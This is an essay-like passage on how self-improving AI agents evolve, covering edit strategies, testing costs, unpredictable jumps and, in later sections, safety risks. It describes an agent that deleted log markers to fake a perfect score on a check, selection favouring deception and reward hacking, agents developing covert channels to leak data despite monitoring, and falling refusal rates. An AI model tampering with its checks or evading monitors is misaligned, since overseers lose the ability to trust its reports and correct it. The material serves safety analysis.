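Language models outperform random edits because they can use information that random edits ignore. *Evolution through Large Models* (2022) compared the two on programs with known bugs. Each method had to repair a program in a single edit, and only the language model could use the plain-English description of what the program was supposed to do. This information matters most when several changes must be made together. If a random edit has a 1 in 100 chance of fixing one bug, fixing three at once would take about a million attempts on average.

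*ELMER* (2026), a more recent comparison, found a moderate advantage for directed change. It evolves trading rules, describing mutations in ordinary language before turning them into code. Of the variants that ran, 9 per cent were much worse than their parents, compared with 14 per cent for random changes to the program's structure. The size of an edit also predicted the size of its effect better (a correlation of 0.88, compared with 0.44), so a cautious edit was more likely to have a small effect. These figures don't translate into a general speed-up, and the differences are much smaller than that between 145 generations and 6.

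Directed proposals may also be too similar to one another. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) examines this risk by having a language model edit a program repeatedly and comparing the results with those of randomly replacing its parts. In the coding example, if directed edits gained two problems on average but had half the spread of blind edits, the best of ten directed edits would gain about 3.5 problems, compared with 3.1 for the best of ten blind edits. With 1,000 edits of each kind, the best directed edit would gain about 5.2 problems and the best blind edit about 6.5.

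### The time it takes to test

Lo and Zhao count generations rather than hours. In their example, agent-directed evolution needs about 23 times fewer generations than selection alone, but it would take just as long if each of its generations lasted 23 times as long. Testing variants side by side avoids some of this delay. If they have to be tested one at a time, the number of variants that gives the fastest adaptation also minimises cost.

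In current coding agents, testing an edit takes far more resources than writing it. In *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada, 2026), writing a modification cost $0.12 and used 0.186 hours of processor time. Testing the modified agent on 50 programming tasks cost $6.00 and used 2.6 hours, or 93 per cent of the processor time for the two steps. If the steps ran one after the other, an editor that worked instantly would make the whole cycle only about 7 per cent faster. A better editor could still save a lot of time by needing fewer tests.

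Fu and colleagues reduced the delay by having a language model compare the code of two agents and choose the more promising one. Each comparison cost about four cents, and each new agent needed at most ten comparisons. Their program used these rankings to continue editing while the slower tests were still running. One 30-step search took 6.7 hours and produced an agent that solved 31.1 per cent of the full Polyglot benchmark, slightly more than the 30.5 per cent for the Huxley-Gödel Machine with the same coding model. Most of the time saved came from running editing and testing in parallel.

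Tests that use less compute can waste time later if they pick the wrong variant. The more candidates there are, the more likely it is that the top score is partly due to luck. If a test's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with true quality, the top scorer out of ten is on average only about 0.77 standard deviations better than the mean, compared with 1.54 if the scores matched true quality perfectly.

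This happened in another experiment by Fu and colleagues, on command-line tasks. The agent with the best search score solved 19 of 50 tasks, up from 14 for the starting agent. But over three runs of the full 89-task benchmark, it averaged 25, one fewer than the starting agent. The agent that the language model ranked highest had solved only 18 tasks in the search, but it averaged 32.7 on the full benchmark. From the code alone, the model had flagged that the main new feature of the agent with the best search score was switched off by default.

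Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, went further and removed task tests from the loop altogether. Their system, ELITE, makes seven separate edits to one parent. A language model then reads the edited programs and builds a single successor from the changes that seem to work well together. Automatic checks confirm that the successor runs, but nobody measures how well it solves problems until the search is over. They compared it with two older systems on 60 tasks from a software-engineering benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, using the same starting agent and language model:

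| System | Task tests during search | Time | Modifications per hour | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 810 | 43.15 hours | 0.58 | 86.7% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 800 | 15.66 hours | 3.77 | 88.3% |
| ELITE | 0 | 4.90 hours | 16.35 | 85.6% |

All three systems started at 60 per cent, and the final scores are averages of three runs. Removing the tests saved a great deal of time for a small loss in score. But one of the two older systems took nearly three times as long as the other while running almost the same number of tests, so the way a system organises its work also affects how long it takes.

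ELITE also showed diminishing returns from extra variants. Its average score over three benchmarks rose from 70.5 per cent with three edits per generation to 74.8 with five and 76.1 with seven, then fell to 75.6 with nine.

Without the automatic checks, the final score on the 60 tasks was 59.4 per cent, slightly below the agent's starting score. Even with them, performance fell twice during the one run that Ren and colleagues examined closely, and the system could not detect the drops. When they instead tested all seven edited programs on 30 of those tasks and kept the best, the final score was 91.7 per cent, though they tried this only once.

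How much testing can be shortened depends on the problem. In September 2026, as Lo and Zhao recount, OpenAI reported that about 10,000 agents working in parallel had found a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow, in about 88 hours. The agents then spent 17 hours writing and verifying it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. A new way of training a language model is harder to check, because someone has to train a model with it, and a small trial may not predict what happens at full size. If each generation takes a month to train and test, six generations take half a year, while 145 generations of a minute each take less than three hours.

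## Why change can come suddenly and resist prediction

An average adaptation time, such as 145 generations, does not show how uneven progress can be. A lineage may go thousands of generations without visible progress and then improve greatly in a single generation.

Suppose a population produces 100 offspring per generation, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of having a certain useful change. The chance that at least one offspring has it is just under 10 per cent, so the change takes about 10 generations to appear. Now suppose two equally rare changes help only together and have to occur in the same offspring. The chance is then 1 in a million per offspring, or about 1 in 10,000 per generation, so the average wait is about 10,000 generations.

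A designer that understands why both changes matter can write them into one offspring and remove the wait. For a coding agent, the two changes might be adding a function that saves test results and another that reads them.

Without a designer, it is almost impossible to predict when the pair will appear. About one run in ten would produce it within 1,000 generations, and about one in twenty would still lack it after 30,000. A run that has gone 10,000 generations without success would still take another 10,000 on average, because it is no closer than when it started.

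If the first change is useful alone, the wait can fall from 10,000 generations to a few dozen. The first change appears after about 10 generations and, if it doubles the number of successors, spreads through nearly all of the population in about 13 more. The second change then appears after another 10 or so.

### Stepping stones in Avida

Avida is a software platform in which small programs copy themselves, mutate and compete. In the earlier Tierra system, selection favoured only fast copying, but Avida can also reward programs with extra processor time for doing calculations (Fortuna, Zaman and colleagues, *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*, 2013). *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) used these rewards to test how much intermediate steps matter.

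Each population began with 3,600 copies of a program of 50 instructions. Fifteen of the instructions copied the program and the rest did nothing. Copying introduced about one mutation in every four or five offspring. Programs received more processor time if they performed any of nine logic functions on binary numbers. The easiest function doubled a program's processor time, and the hardest, EQU, multiplied it by 32. To perform EQU, a program had to compare two numbers and output a 1 wherever their digits matched. The shortest program for EQU that the researchers could write had 19 instructions.

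Over about 16,000 generations, 23 of the 50 populations evolved EQU. Another 50 populations were rewarded only for EQU, and none evolved it, even though they produced about 75 per cent more variants. No particular stepping stone was essential. When the researchers withdrew the rewards for one or two of the simpler functions, 124 of 360 populations still evolved EQU.

Fitness both rose and fell on the way to EQU. In the population that Lenski and colleagues examined most closely, 111 changes led from the ancestor to the first program that could perform EQU. Of these, 45 raised fitness, 48 had no effect and 18 lowered it. The change just before EQU destroyed one of the simplest functions and cut fitness by more than half. Only two programs had that damaged code, but the next mutation in their line produced EQU. When the researchers reversed the harmful mutation, the program could no longer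 perform EQU, so the damage had been necessary. The same was true in two of the other 22 successful populations.

That last mutation changed only one instruction, but EQU depended on 35 of the program's 60 instructions, 22 of which also served simpler functions. Gaining EQU multiplied the program's reward by 32, but the mutation also removed a function worth a factor of four, so the total reward rose eightfold in a single step. A script that deleted every variant scoring below its parent would have deleted this lineage one step before EQU appeared. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive protects against losing lineages this way.

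Avida's mutations are random, whereas a language model that knows what EQU means could probably write it directly. Stepping stones matter more for abilities that nobody knows how to write yet, or that nobody has thought of. *A Case Study of the De Novo Evolution* describes Avida programs that evolved a way to count their steps. This was "initially a complete surprise" to the researchers, whose experiment had not required any measure of distance.

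### Preparation that scores don't show

In 1988, Lenski founded 12 laboratory populations of *E. coli* from a single bacterium. Their flasks contained a little glucose, which the bacteria eat, and plenty of citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use when oxygen is present. For more than 30,000 generations, none of the populations used the citrate. By generation 31,500, one population contained bacteria that did, and it became several times denser after further mutations improved the ability.

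The change might have required an extremely rare mutation, which could have happened at any time in any flask, or a fairly ordinary mutation that worked only in bacteria with the right earlier mutations. Lenski's group had been freezing samples throughout the experiment, so they could revive bacteria from different dates and let them evolve again. Holmes (2008), in *Bacteria make major evolutionary shift in the lab*, describes this as replaying history.

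Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells descended from the original ancestor, or among 9 trillion cells from samples taken in the first 15,000 generations. Later samples produced citrate users repeatedly. This suggested that at least one preparatory mutation had occurred by about generation 20,000, more than 10,000 generations before anyone saw a citrate user. Genome sequencing later showed that the bacteria had always carried a gene for a suitable transporter. The decisive mutation duplicated this gene and put the copy next to a genetic switch that is on when oxygen is present.

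The long wait also depended on the conditions. In 2016, Dustin Van Hofwegen and colleagues put *E. coli* in flasks where citrate was almost the only food, and citrate users evolved within 100 generations, sometimes within a dozen or so. Their result weakens the claim that citrate use is an extraordinary innovation. But it also makes forecasting harder, because 30,000 generations of failure in one environment were little help in predicting how the same species would evolve in another.

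An AI agent's test score can hide preparation too. Two agents might both solve 47 problems when only one has started saving its results in a form that a later tool can use. Their scores would not reflect this difference until that tool arrived.

### The first program that copies itself

Avida starts with a program that can already copy itself. In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues instead started with random code and waited to see if anything would begin to copy itself.

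Researchers filled a "soup" with 131,072 strings of 64 random bytes and treated each string as a program in a very simple language. Only 10 of the 256 possible byte values were instructions. The simulation repeatedly picked two programs, joined them end to end, ran the result for a limited time, and split it again. Since the instructions could overwrite any part of the joined string, each program could change itself or the program it was joined to. The researchers set no goal and did not score the programs.

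In 40 per cent of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs took over the soup within 16,000 epochs, or rounds of interaction. To detect a takeover, the researchers calculated

high-order entropy = entropy per byte − compressed size per byte,

with both terms in bits. The first term measures how varied the individual bytes are, and the second measures how much room the soup takes up after a standard compression program has shortened it. Random bytes have an entropy of 8 bits each and hardly compress at all, so the difference is about 0. If one program with 64 different bytes filled the soup, the entropy would be 6 bits per byte, but the compressed file would be tiny, so the difference would be close to 6. High-order entropy therefore jumps when copies spread.

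As a second check, the researchers gave every byte a label that travelled with it when a program copied it. In runs without a takeover, the number of different labels fell slowly from about 8 million to 3 million. In a takeover, the number collapsed because copies of a few bytes had replaced the rest. In one run, the researchers traced the labels back to a single program at around epoch 2,355.

A successful self-copier spreads quickly because its number of copies can keep doubling. It can grow from one program to half of the soup in only 16 doublings. But most self-copiers fail. One that the researchers wrote by hand and added to the soup took over within 128 epochs in only 22 per cent of runs, since another program could overwrite it before it spread.

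Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that self-copiers arose mainly because programs modified themselves and each other, with random mutation playing a smaller part. Several members of the same team have since questioned this. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, built a direct test that runs a program beside random bytes, takes the copy it makes, and repeats this five times to see whether the copy still works. This let them find the first self-copier even if it died out immediately. They then compared the soup with simply generating random programs:

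| Source of programs | Average number tested before the first self-copier |
|---|---|
| Interactions in the soup | 5 million |
| Random bytes, all equally likely | 29 million |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| As above, with the value 64 added to the instruction group | 94,000 |

The value 64 helps because it is the distance between the starts of adjacent programs. The results in the last two rows therefore rely on some human knowledge of the language, but they show that interaction isn't an unusually good way to find self-copiers. Interaction is still necessary for a takeover. When the researchers limited how far programs could build on previously copied sequences, self-copiers continued to appear but stopped taking over.

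The programming language also affects whether and how soon self-copiers take over. In a version of Forth that allows a one-byte self-copier, they took over within 1,000 epochs in nearly all runs. In SUBLEQ, where the shortest known self-copier has 60 bytes, none appeared in billions of executions. Someone who knew these lengths could have guessed which soup would change first, but not in which epoch.

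These soups contain nothing like an AI agent, so their rates do not indicate how often new replicators would appear in one. But the distinction between a replicator appearing and taking over still applies. A measure of the whole system, such as high-order entropy, detects a replicator only after it has multiplied, while a direct test for copying can find the first one.

### Importing finished parts

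Bacteria can acquire genes from other bacteria, including quite different species, through horizontal gene transfer, so they don't always have to wait for their own mutations. One lineage may spend a long time evolving resistance to an antibiotic, and another can then gain it in a single step. Rocha writes in *From Trading Genes to Crafting New Tricks* that countless dramatic changes in bacteria spread this way.

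Müller and colleagues expect evolvable AI to do something similar with software, in a plug-and-play form of evolution. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* explains their argument that a language model could predict what function it needs to survive and replicate, then find code for that function and add it to itself. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* adds that adapters and merged models would also let AI systems combine useful changes from different sources.

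Suppose a tool requires five specific changes, none useful without the others, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring in a given offspring. A population with 100 offspring per generation would take about ten trillion generations on average to produce one with all five. But if the finished tool is in a public code library, an agent can add it in one edit.

LMU Munich's *How bacteria domesticate foreign DNA* (2026) reports that the foreign genes bacteria acquire through gene transfer can be disruptive as well as useful. An imported software tool can also cause problems, since it may expect different inputs or conflict with existing code. But a coding agent, unlike bacteria, can read the documentation and run a test before it keeps the tool.

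This comparison supports the claim that large jumps are possible, but it doesn't show how often they would happen. It also shows why forecasts based on a lineage's own history can fail. An agent might make no progress for 50 generations and then jump ahead because somebody outside the project had just published a tool it needed.

### When evolvability evolves

The supply of useful variants can improve. Zaman, Meyer and colleagues (2014) demonstrated this in *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* by adding parasites to Avida. A program could get the resources it needed by performing any of the nine logic functions, with no bonus for harder ones. A parasite could infect a program only if they had a function in common, and it then took 80 per cent of the program's processor time. Hosts could escape by switching to a function that the parasites lacked.

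EQU evolved in 17 of 50 host populations with parasites and in none of 50 without them. The parasites often kept the ability to infect earlier kinds of host, so returning to an old function rarely helped hosts escape. When the researchers replayed a recorded sequence of parasites, which could not respond to the hosts, the hosts evolved less complex functions.

To measure evolvability, Zaman and colleagues took the most common host from each population at the end of the experiment and tried every possible change to a single instruction. Changes that replaced one function with another were more than ten times as common in hosts that had evolved with parasites. These hosts were also more evolvable when the researchers compared only pairs that performed identical functions. Selection can't reward a program for improvements its descendants have yet to make, but lineages that switched functions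 easily were more likely to survive, and they passed on the code that made switching easy.

Paul Rainey and colleagues reported a similar result in bacteria in 2025. For about three years, they required lineages to switch back and forth between two forms and replaced lineages that failed with copies of those that succeeded. One lineage evolved a short stretch of DNA that mutated up to 10,000 times as often as before, and these mutations switched the bacteria between the two forms.

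In both experiments, the bacteria or programs became better at a kind of change that their environment repeatedly required. Although this is narrower than a general ability to invent, it means that a lineage may change faster in future than its past rate suggests, particularly if its evaluators keep changing. The Red Queen Gödel Machine's replaceable evaluators might favour agents that adapt quickly, as well as agents that do well on the current test.

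### What remains predictable

Solé, Kempes and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems* that physics, chemistry and mathematics limit evolution to a fairly small set of workable designs. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould held the opposing view that rerunning the history of life would produce an entirely different outcome. Unrelated lineages often evolve similar solutions, such as the camera-like eyes of squid and vertebrates. Biologists call this convergent evolution. Many different genetic sequences can also produce the same function, so evolution doesn't have to find one particular sequence among an astronomical number.

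Solé and colleagues give examples of successful predictions about the general form of life. In 1927, the biologist Nikolai Koltsov proposed that heredity depends on giant double-stranded molecules, with each strand serving as a template for copying. Scientists did not discover the structure of DNA until 1953. Koltsov mistakenly thought the molecules were proteins, but he was right about their broad design.

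The experiments that produced surprises were also quite repeatable in other respects. All 12 of Lenski's bacterial populations became fitter in their flasks, quickly at first and then more slowly, and a simple curve based on the earlier generations predicted later average fitness well. In Avida, the 23 successful populations all reached the same function, EQU, by different routes that took between 51 and 721 steps. When Zaman and colleagues started some populations with only the simplest function and others with only EQU, those with parasites approached the same average complexity from both directions.

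Sudden individual changes can add up to a smooth trend. Suppose an AI lineage lacks 1,000 skills, and each missing skill independently has a 1 per cent chance of appearing in any month. The lineage would gain about 10 skills in the first month, give or take 3, and about 114 in the first year, give or take 10. A chart of the total would look smooth, as many charts of AI capability do, but a forecast of when a particular skill would appear could easily be off by years. If the skills instead depended on a shared missing part, they could arrive together, and the total would jump.

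I think the contingency and convergence camps are mostly describing evolution at different levels of detail. Convergence is a good reason to expect AI lineages under strong selection for coding ability to get better at finding bugs, planning and using memory, but it is much less help in predicting which version will first learn to disable a monitor, or when.

### The predictions that safety needs

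Predictions of average progress help people plan, for example, how much testing capacity they will need next year, but safety usually depends on the most dangerous variant. Engineers need a reliable upper limit on the chance that any variant will do serious harm before someone can stop it, though they don't have to know which edit will cause trouble.

Establishing such a limit by observation takes a very large number of variants. Suppose that 1,000 variants have all behaved safely. The true rate of dangerous variants could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, since even at that rate 1,000 variants would all be safe about 5 per cent of the time. With 100 variants per generation, a rate of 3 in 1,000 would produce a dangerous one about every four generations. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in a million, the engineer would need to observe about 3 million variants, all of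 them safe.

Even that calculation assumes that future variants come from the same source as past ones. An imported tool can suddenly make this assumption false, and so can a preparatory mutation, even without changing any score.

Rana and Singh call for measurable thresholds. Setting them would require measuring what a lineage could become, which an ordinary benchmark doesn't do, but it would not require forecasting particular variants.

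The citrate experiment suggests one such measurement. Developers who keep old versions of an agent could restart each of them many times in a sealed environment and count how often a dangerous ability appears. If it appeared in 1 of 200 restarts from an early version and 20 of 200 from a recent one, they would know that the lineage was getting closer to it, even if its benchmark scores had stayed the same. But they would have to choose the ability in advance, so this method could miss something as unexpected as Avida's step counter.

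## What selection favours besides the intended skill

Selection spreads anything that raises a variant's score or its number of copies, whether that is real skill or a trick like finding the file with the answers. Researchers saw such tricks spread in evolving software decades before language models could write code.

### Parasites in Tierra

Around 1990, the ecologist Tom Ray built Tierra, a system in which small programs copied themselves inside a computer's memory, with no test or breeder. In *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, Ray treats processor time as the programs' energy and memory as their raw material. The memory held 60,000 instructions, according to Messenger's *Digital Darwinism* (1992), an article from the University of Delaware. Mutations came from random flips of single bits. Once the memory was full, a function called the reaper deleted old or defective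 programs to make room, according to Stanford University.

The first program was 80 instructions long and could only copy itself. Programs could run each other's code but not overwrite it. Before long, a 45-instruction program appeared that had lost its copying code and ran a neighbour's instead. With fewer instructions to copy, it could produce nearly 1.8 times as many offspring as the original in the same processor time. It was a parasite, because it could reproduce only near hosts that had the missing code.

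Some hosts then became immune. Others became hyper-parasites, which took over the processor time of any parasite that tried to use their code. Later programs could reproduce only in groups, and cheats appeared that diverted the group's processor time to themselves. Ray (1995) reports that all of these programs descended from one ancestor that contained only the code for self-replication.

Parasitism in Tierra was a normal result of selection, since fitness there meant only leaving copies. An AI lineage could produce something similar wherever one agent can use another's work. An agent that submitted its neighbours' solutions would score well without any skill of its own, as long as some of those neighbours were capable.

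### Beating a test

Unwanted traits also spread when a researcher does set a goal. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects many cases of what it calls misspecified fitness functions, which measure something other than what the researcher wanted.

A researcher wanted simulated creatures made of blocks to evolve jumping. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached, and some creatures evolved into tall towers that didn't move. He then scored the height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground. Some scores rose almost tenfold, but when he watched the creatures, he saw that they still weren't jumping. They had a heavy top on a long thin pole. They kicked off with the foot of the pole and toppled over, which swung the foot high into the air.

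The other case involved Avida, the platform on which programs evolved the EQU function. Charles Ofria, one of its creators, wanted to stop programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted any that copied faster than its parent. Copying speeds stayed level for a while and then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the programs had evolved to stop copying when they received them. Ofria switched to random inputs like those in the main environment. Certain tasks sped up copying, and programs then evolved to perform them only some of the time, so they often passed the test and copied faster afterwards.

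Ofria deleted the programs that revealed their speed, leaving only those that happened not to, even though none of the programs had a concept of a test or any intention to hide.

### When deception adds to fitness

In the same sense, deception can mean any property that raises an evaluator's opinion of a program without making the program more useful. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, adds deception to the model of programs that design their successors. Each program has two parts, c for its capability and d for its deception strategy, and its fitness is

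f(c, d) = f_C(c) + f_D(d).

Harris also assumes that the two parts evolve independently. The chance that program (c, d) designs program (c′, d′) is the chance of going from c to c′ multiplied by the chance of going from d to d′. Being deceptive therefore doesn't affect how good a program is at designing capable successors.

Under these assumptions, selection maximises both capability and deception. If the best reachable capability contributes 8 units of fitness and the best reachable deception contributes 2, the highest reachable fitness is 10, because the two vary independently and some lineage can come close to both maxima. If every program also leaves some locked copies of itself, the convergence theorem applies and mean fitness approaches 10. If deception's average contribution stayed at 1.5, mean fitness could not exceed 9.5, so deception has to approach its maximum too.

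The theorem doesn't specify how quickly this happens, but one round of selection can have a large effect. Suppose a variant's score is the sum of its skill and its deception, which are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. The score then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The best of 100 variants scores on average 2.5 standard deviations, or about 3.5 points, above the mean. Skill and deception contribute equally, so the winner is expected to be about 1.8 standard deviations above average in both. If the evaluator measured only skill, the winner would be expected to be 2.5 standard deviations above average in skill and average in deception.

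If the two vary by different amounts, the winner's expected deception, in standard deviations of deception, is

e_n × σ_D / √(σ_S² + σ_D²),

where σ_S and σ_D are the standard deviations of skill and deception, and e_n is the expected best of n draws from a standard bell curve (2.5 for 100 draws). When deception varies half as much as skill, the winner is still 1.1 standard deviations above average in deception. When skill varies half as much as deception, the figure is 2.2.

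The last case could become common late in a search. Once nearly all variants solve the problems that test real skill, they differ little in skill, and more of the remaining difference in scores comes from exploits. Iacob and colleagues' searches stalled at this point, where a test may still reward the best exploit even though it can no longer identify the best programmer.

Harris's assumptions won't always hold. If an agent has limited computing time, any time it uses to fool the evaluator is unavailable for the task, and selection favours whichever use raises the score more. Detection also changes the result. Suppose a script gives agents successors in proportion to their scores, and a trick adds 5 points to an honest score of 47, but any agent caught using it gets zero. The trick increases an agent's expected number of successors only if the chance of detection is below 5/52, or about 10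 per cent. Even a fairly weak check could therefore make selection disfavour this trick, though it would also favour tricks that are harder to detect.

Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computational task, instead of human judgement. This would remove the selection for deceiving human evaluators, but programs could still evolve reward hacking, scoring well without doing what the score was meant to measure. The toppling creatures did this under an objective measure. Objective tests also leave out qualities that are hard to score, such as honesty with a user, so selection does nothing to maintain them.

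### More search toward the wrong target

An evaluator can also be wrong without anything deceiving it. Lo and Zhao examine this with their model of a lineage that chooses between two actions. The lineage does best when a share p of it chooses action *a*, but the evaluator keeps whichever variant is closest to a different value, p̃, and learning also moves toward p̃.

The agent's regret relative to the evaluator's target, p̃, declines exactly as fast as it would with a correct evaluator, so more variants bring the agent to p̃ sooner. Its regret relative to the true optimum never reaches zero but approaches R_p(p̃), the regret from matching p̃ exactly.

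Suppose the agent starts at 0.4, the best behaviour is 0.6 and the evaluator's target is 0.7. With the earlier settings (λ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5) and one variant per generation, an average step closes about a third of the remaining gap to the target. The agent moves to about 0.50, then 0.56, then 0.61, which brings its true performance almost to the optimum. As it continues toward 0.7, its true performance falls while its evaluator score keeps rising. With ten variants per generation, it passes the optimum in the second generation instead of the third. A developer who compared evaluator scores with real results only in the first generation or two would conclude that the evaluator worked.

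In this example, the agent still improves, as its true regret falls from 0.081 to 0.023. With a target of 0.3, its true regret would rise to 0.192.

The model also contains a second lineage that behaves correctly from the start. Real outcomes determine how many offspring each lineage leaves, so the correct lineage eventually takes over. If it starts as 1 in 10,000 of the population, it needs about 50 generations to reach half when the evaluator's target is 0.3, but about 400 when the target is 0.7. Smaller errors take longer to correct because they reduce the mistaken lineage's offspring by less.

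A self-modifying agent may not benefit from this correction, which requires that a correct lineage already exist and that success in the real environment affect which variants reproduce. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, benchmark scores determine which agents are likely to become parents, so poor performance in real use doesn't reduce an agent's chance of becoming a parent unless its benchmark score also falls. Lo and Zhao's earlier simplifications also apply here, except that every variant now moves toward the evaluator's target.

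### An agent that disabled its check

The Darwin Gödel Machine provides a clear case of tampering. Zhang and colleagues used it to try to reduce false reports about tools, in which an agent claimed to have run tests it hadn't run. Their check relied on markers in the agent's logs. Lo and Zhao recount that one descendant earned a perfect score by removing the markers instead of solving the underlying problem. It had been instructed to leave the markers alone. Zhang and colleagues could trace the change because the system records every edit.

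One agent in a side experiment can't show how often tampering occurs. It also doesn't show that selection produced the behaviour, since a language model wrote the edit. Selection affects whether the edit is passed on, because a perfect score gives an agent a better chance of becoming a parent.

The check was automatic, so replacing human judges with objective tests would not have prevented this, but putting the evaluator outside the agent's reach would have. Lenat adopted the same remedy after one of Eurisko's heuristics got itself credited with other heuristics' discoveries, and the hyperagents could not edit their evaluator either. This remedy does not prevent exploits that leave the evaluator intact. The toppling creatures, for example, never changed the code that measured their height.

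A separate evaluator may still make the same mistakes as the system it evaluates. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) warn in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* that evaluators with shared training data may have the same biases. In the Red Queen Gödel Machine's coding experiments, nine in ten accepted edits changed machinery that the coder and its reviewer shared. Iacob and colleagues see this as an advantage because one good edit can improve both. But a bad edit could also weaken both, leaving the reviewer unable to recognise the coder's new fault.

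Held-out checks use tasks that played no part in selection. They are good at exposing an agent that has learned the quirks of particular problems, but they miss tricks that work on every problem of the same kind. For example, an agent that makes failed tests show as passed would do so on new tasks too.

These checks also become less reliable when developers use them repeatedly. Suppose a check wrongly passes 5 per cent of bad agents, and developers use the search to replace each agent that fails. After 20 bad candidates, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one has passed. The check has become part of the selection, as Ofria's did. If passing depends on an inherited trait, the descendants of an agent that passes will also pass more easily.

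Checking new evaluators against known answers, as the Red Queen Gödel Machine does, can miss biases. Iacob and colleagues found that their AI reviewers accepted AI-written papers up to 1.91 times as readily as human-written ones. The team corrected this by rewarding new reviewers for catching AI-written papers that the old ones had accepted, while still requiring accuracy on the known examples. They could do this only because they already knew about the bias. Even then, one reviewer accepted 81 per cent of the papers by one evolved writing agent, while another accepted only 2 per cent. Its acceptance rate had risen with all four reviewers in the comparison, so the agent had probably not just learned to please one of them.

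### Safety losses without an attack

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents become less safe as they improve themselves, even when nobody tries to corrupt them. It examined four routes: further training of the model, accumulated memory, new tools, and changes to the workflow (the sequence of steps and model calls that an agent follows). Safety declined on every route, but not always for the same reason.

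A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open-weight model, collected records of its earlier work in memory while the model's weights stayed fixed. The share of harmful coding requests it refused fell from 99.4 to 54.4 per cent, and the share that succeeded rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent. The agent was reading examples of jobs it had completed, and language models tend to continue patterns in their input, so the changed context could explain both changes without any selection.

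Selection would contribute if some memories spread more than others because of their results. The paper gives the example of a customer-service agent that has memories linking refunds to high ratings and starts offering refunds to customers who didn't ask for them. If the agent retrieved highly rated records more often and modelled new records on them, the habit would be heritable and have a selective advantage.

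On the model route, agents went through ordinary training on tasks and answers they had generated themselves, and their safety generally declined. Gong and colleagues cite studies in which apparently harmless fine-tuning, or further training on a narrower set of examples, also weakened a model's safety behaviour, even though there was no population of competing versions.

In tests of the tool route, agents wrote tools for one task and reused them on other tasks where they were unsafe. For example, a tool that shares files through a public link is harmless for a poster but would expose a confidential document. Agents behaved unsafely in 65.5 per cent of these tests. The tools persist, so the process has heredity, but it involves selection only if tools compete with one another.

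The workflow route comes closest to evolution. A system called AFlow generated alternative workflows, scored them on programming problems and built on the better ones. With Qwen2.5-72B as the model, the agent's refusal rate for harmful coding requests fell from 46.3 to 6.3 per cent. The programming score didn't measure refusals, so it didn't penalise workflows that made them less likely. However, the rejected workflows might have been equally unsafe, in which case writing the workflows caused the drop and selecting among them contributed nothing.

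Gong and colleagues propose a measurement that could separate these explanations:

selection-induced risk shift = Σ p_k r_k − Σ q_k r_k.

Here r_k is the measured risk of candidate k, q_k is its share of the proposals, and p_k is its share after selection. Suppose an agent takes a harmful action in 1 per cent of tests, and three modified copies do so in 2, 2 and 11 per cent. The copies average 5 per cent, so the edits added 4 percentage points. If a script keeps only the third copy because it has the best coding score, selection adds another 6 points. Price's equation divides change into transmission and selection in the same way. The calculation requires safety tests on every copy, so a developer can't do it if the rejected copies were deleted untested.

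Gong and colleagues suggest measuring the effect of self-modification itself by running two matched copies of an agent on identical tasks, with one part, such as memory, frozen in one copy. If only the copy with a changing memory becomes less safe, the memory updates are the likely cause. The comparison wouldn't show whether selection among memories had contributed.

More recent studies that Gong and colleagues review also involve several causes. In one, repeated feedback on their tasks led agents with fixed model weights to develop covert ways to communicate. They leaked confidential information despite explicit restrictions and monitoring of their messages. Further training can't explain this, but the feedback might have worked through selection or just by changing the agents' context. In EAL-Bench, a set of tests for agents with memory, false memories of having permission led agents to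 take unauthorised actions, which is an effect of context.

In other experiments, models that learned reward hacking through reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) went on to misbehave more broadly. This came from training, but evolution may have the same problem, because unwanted traits may be correlated. If another kind of misconduct had a correlation of 0.5 with the deception in the earlier example, the best of 100 variants would be about 0.9 standard deviations above average in that misconduct, even though the misconduct added nothing to the score.

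### Whether isolated systems must become less safe

*The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026), named after a social network for AI agents, makes the much more general claim that no society of AI agents can simultaneously evolve continuously, remain completely isolated and keep its safety unchanged. In an isolated society, the agents learn only from data they generate themselves, with no further human input. The paper measures safety by how far the agents' behaviour diverges from a probability distribution that represents human values.

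Part of the argument uses the data-processing inequality, a theorem from information theory:

I(V; θ_(t+1)) ≤ I(V; θ_t).

V stands for human values, θ_t for the agents in generation t, and I for the information each contains about the other. If each generation learns only from the previous one, it can't recover information about human values that the previous one lost.

Each generation learns from a limited sample, so rare situations can disappear from the data. Suppose a dangerous request that the agents should refuse makes up 1 in 10,000 examples, and each generation learns from 10,000. Any one sample has about a 37 per cent chance of missing it. Over five generations, the chance that at least one sample misses it is about 90 per cent. The agents might then stop refusing the request, and later generations would have no correct example to learn from.

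The inequality allows the amount of information to stay the same, so it doesn't by itself prove that safety has to decline. The decline depends on agents repeatedly relearning their values from imperfect samples. An isolated system could instead keep an exact copy of its original safety examples, or a filter it can't change, while its other parts continue to evolve. Losing information about human values is also different from becoming dangerous. An agent that refused every request would match those values poorly but do little direct harm.

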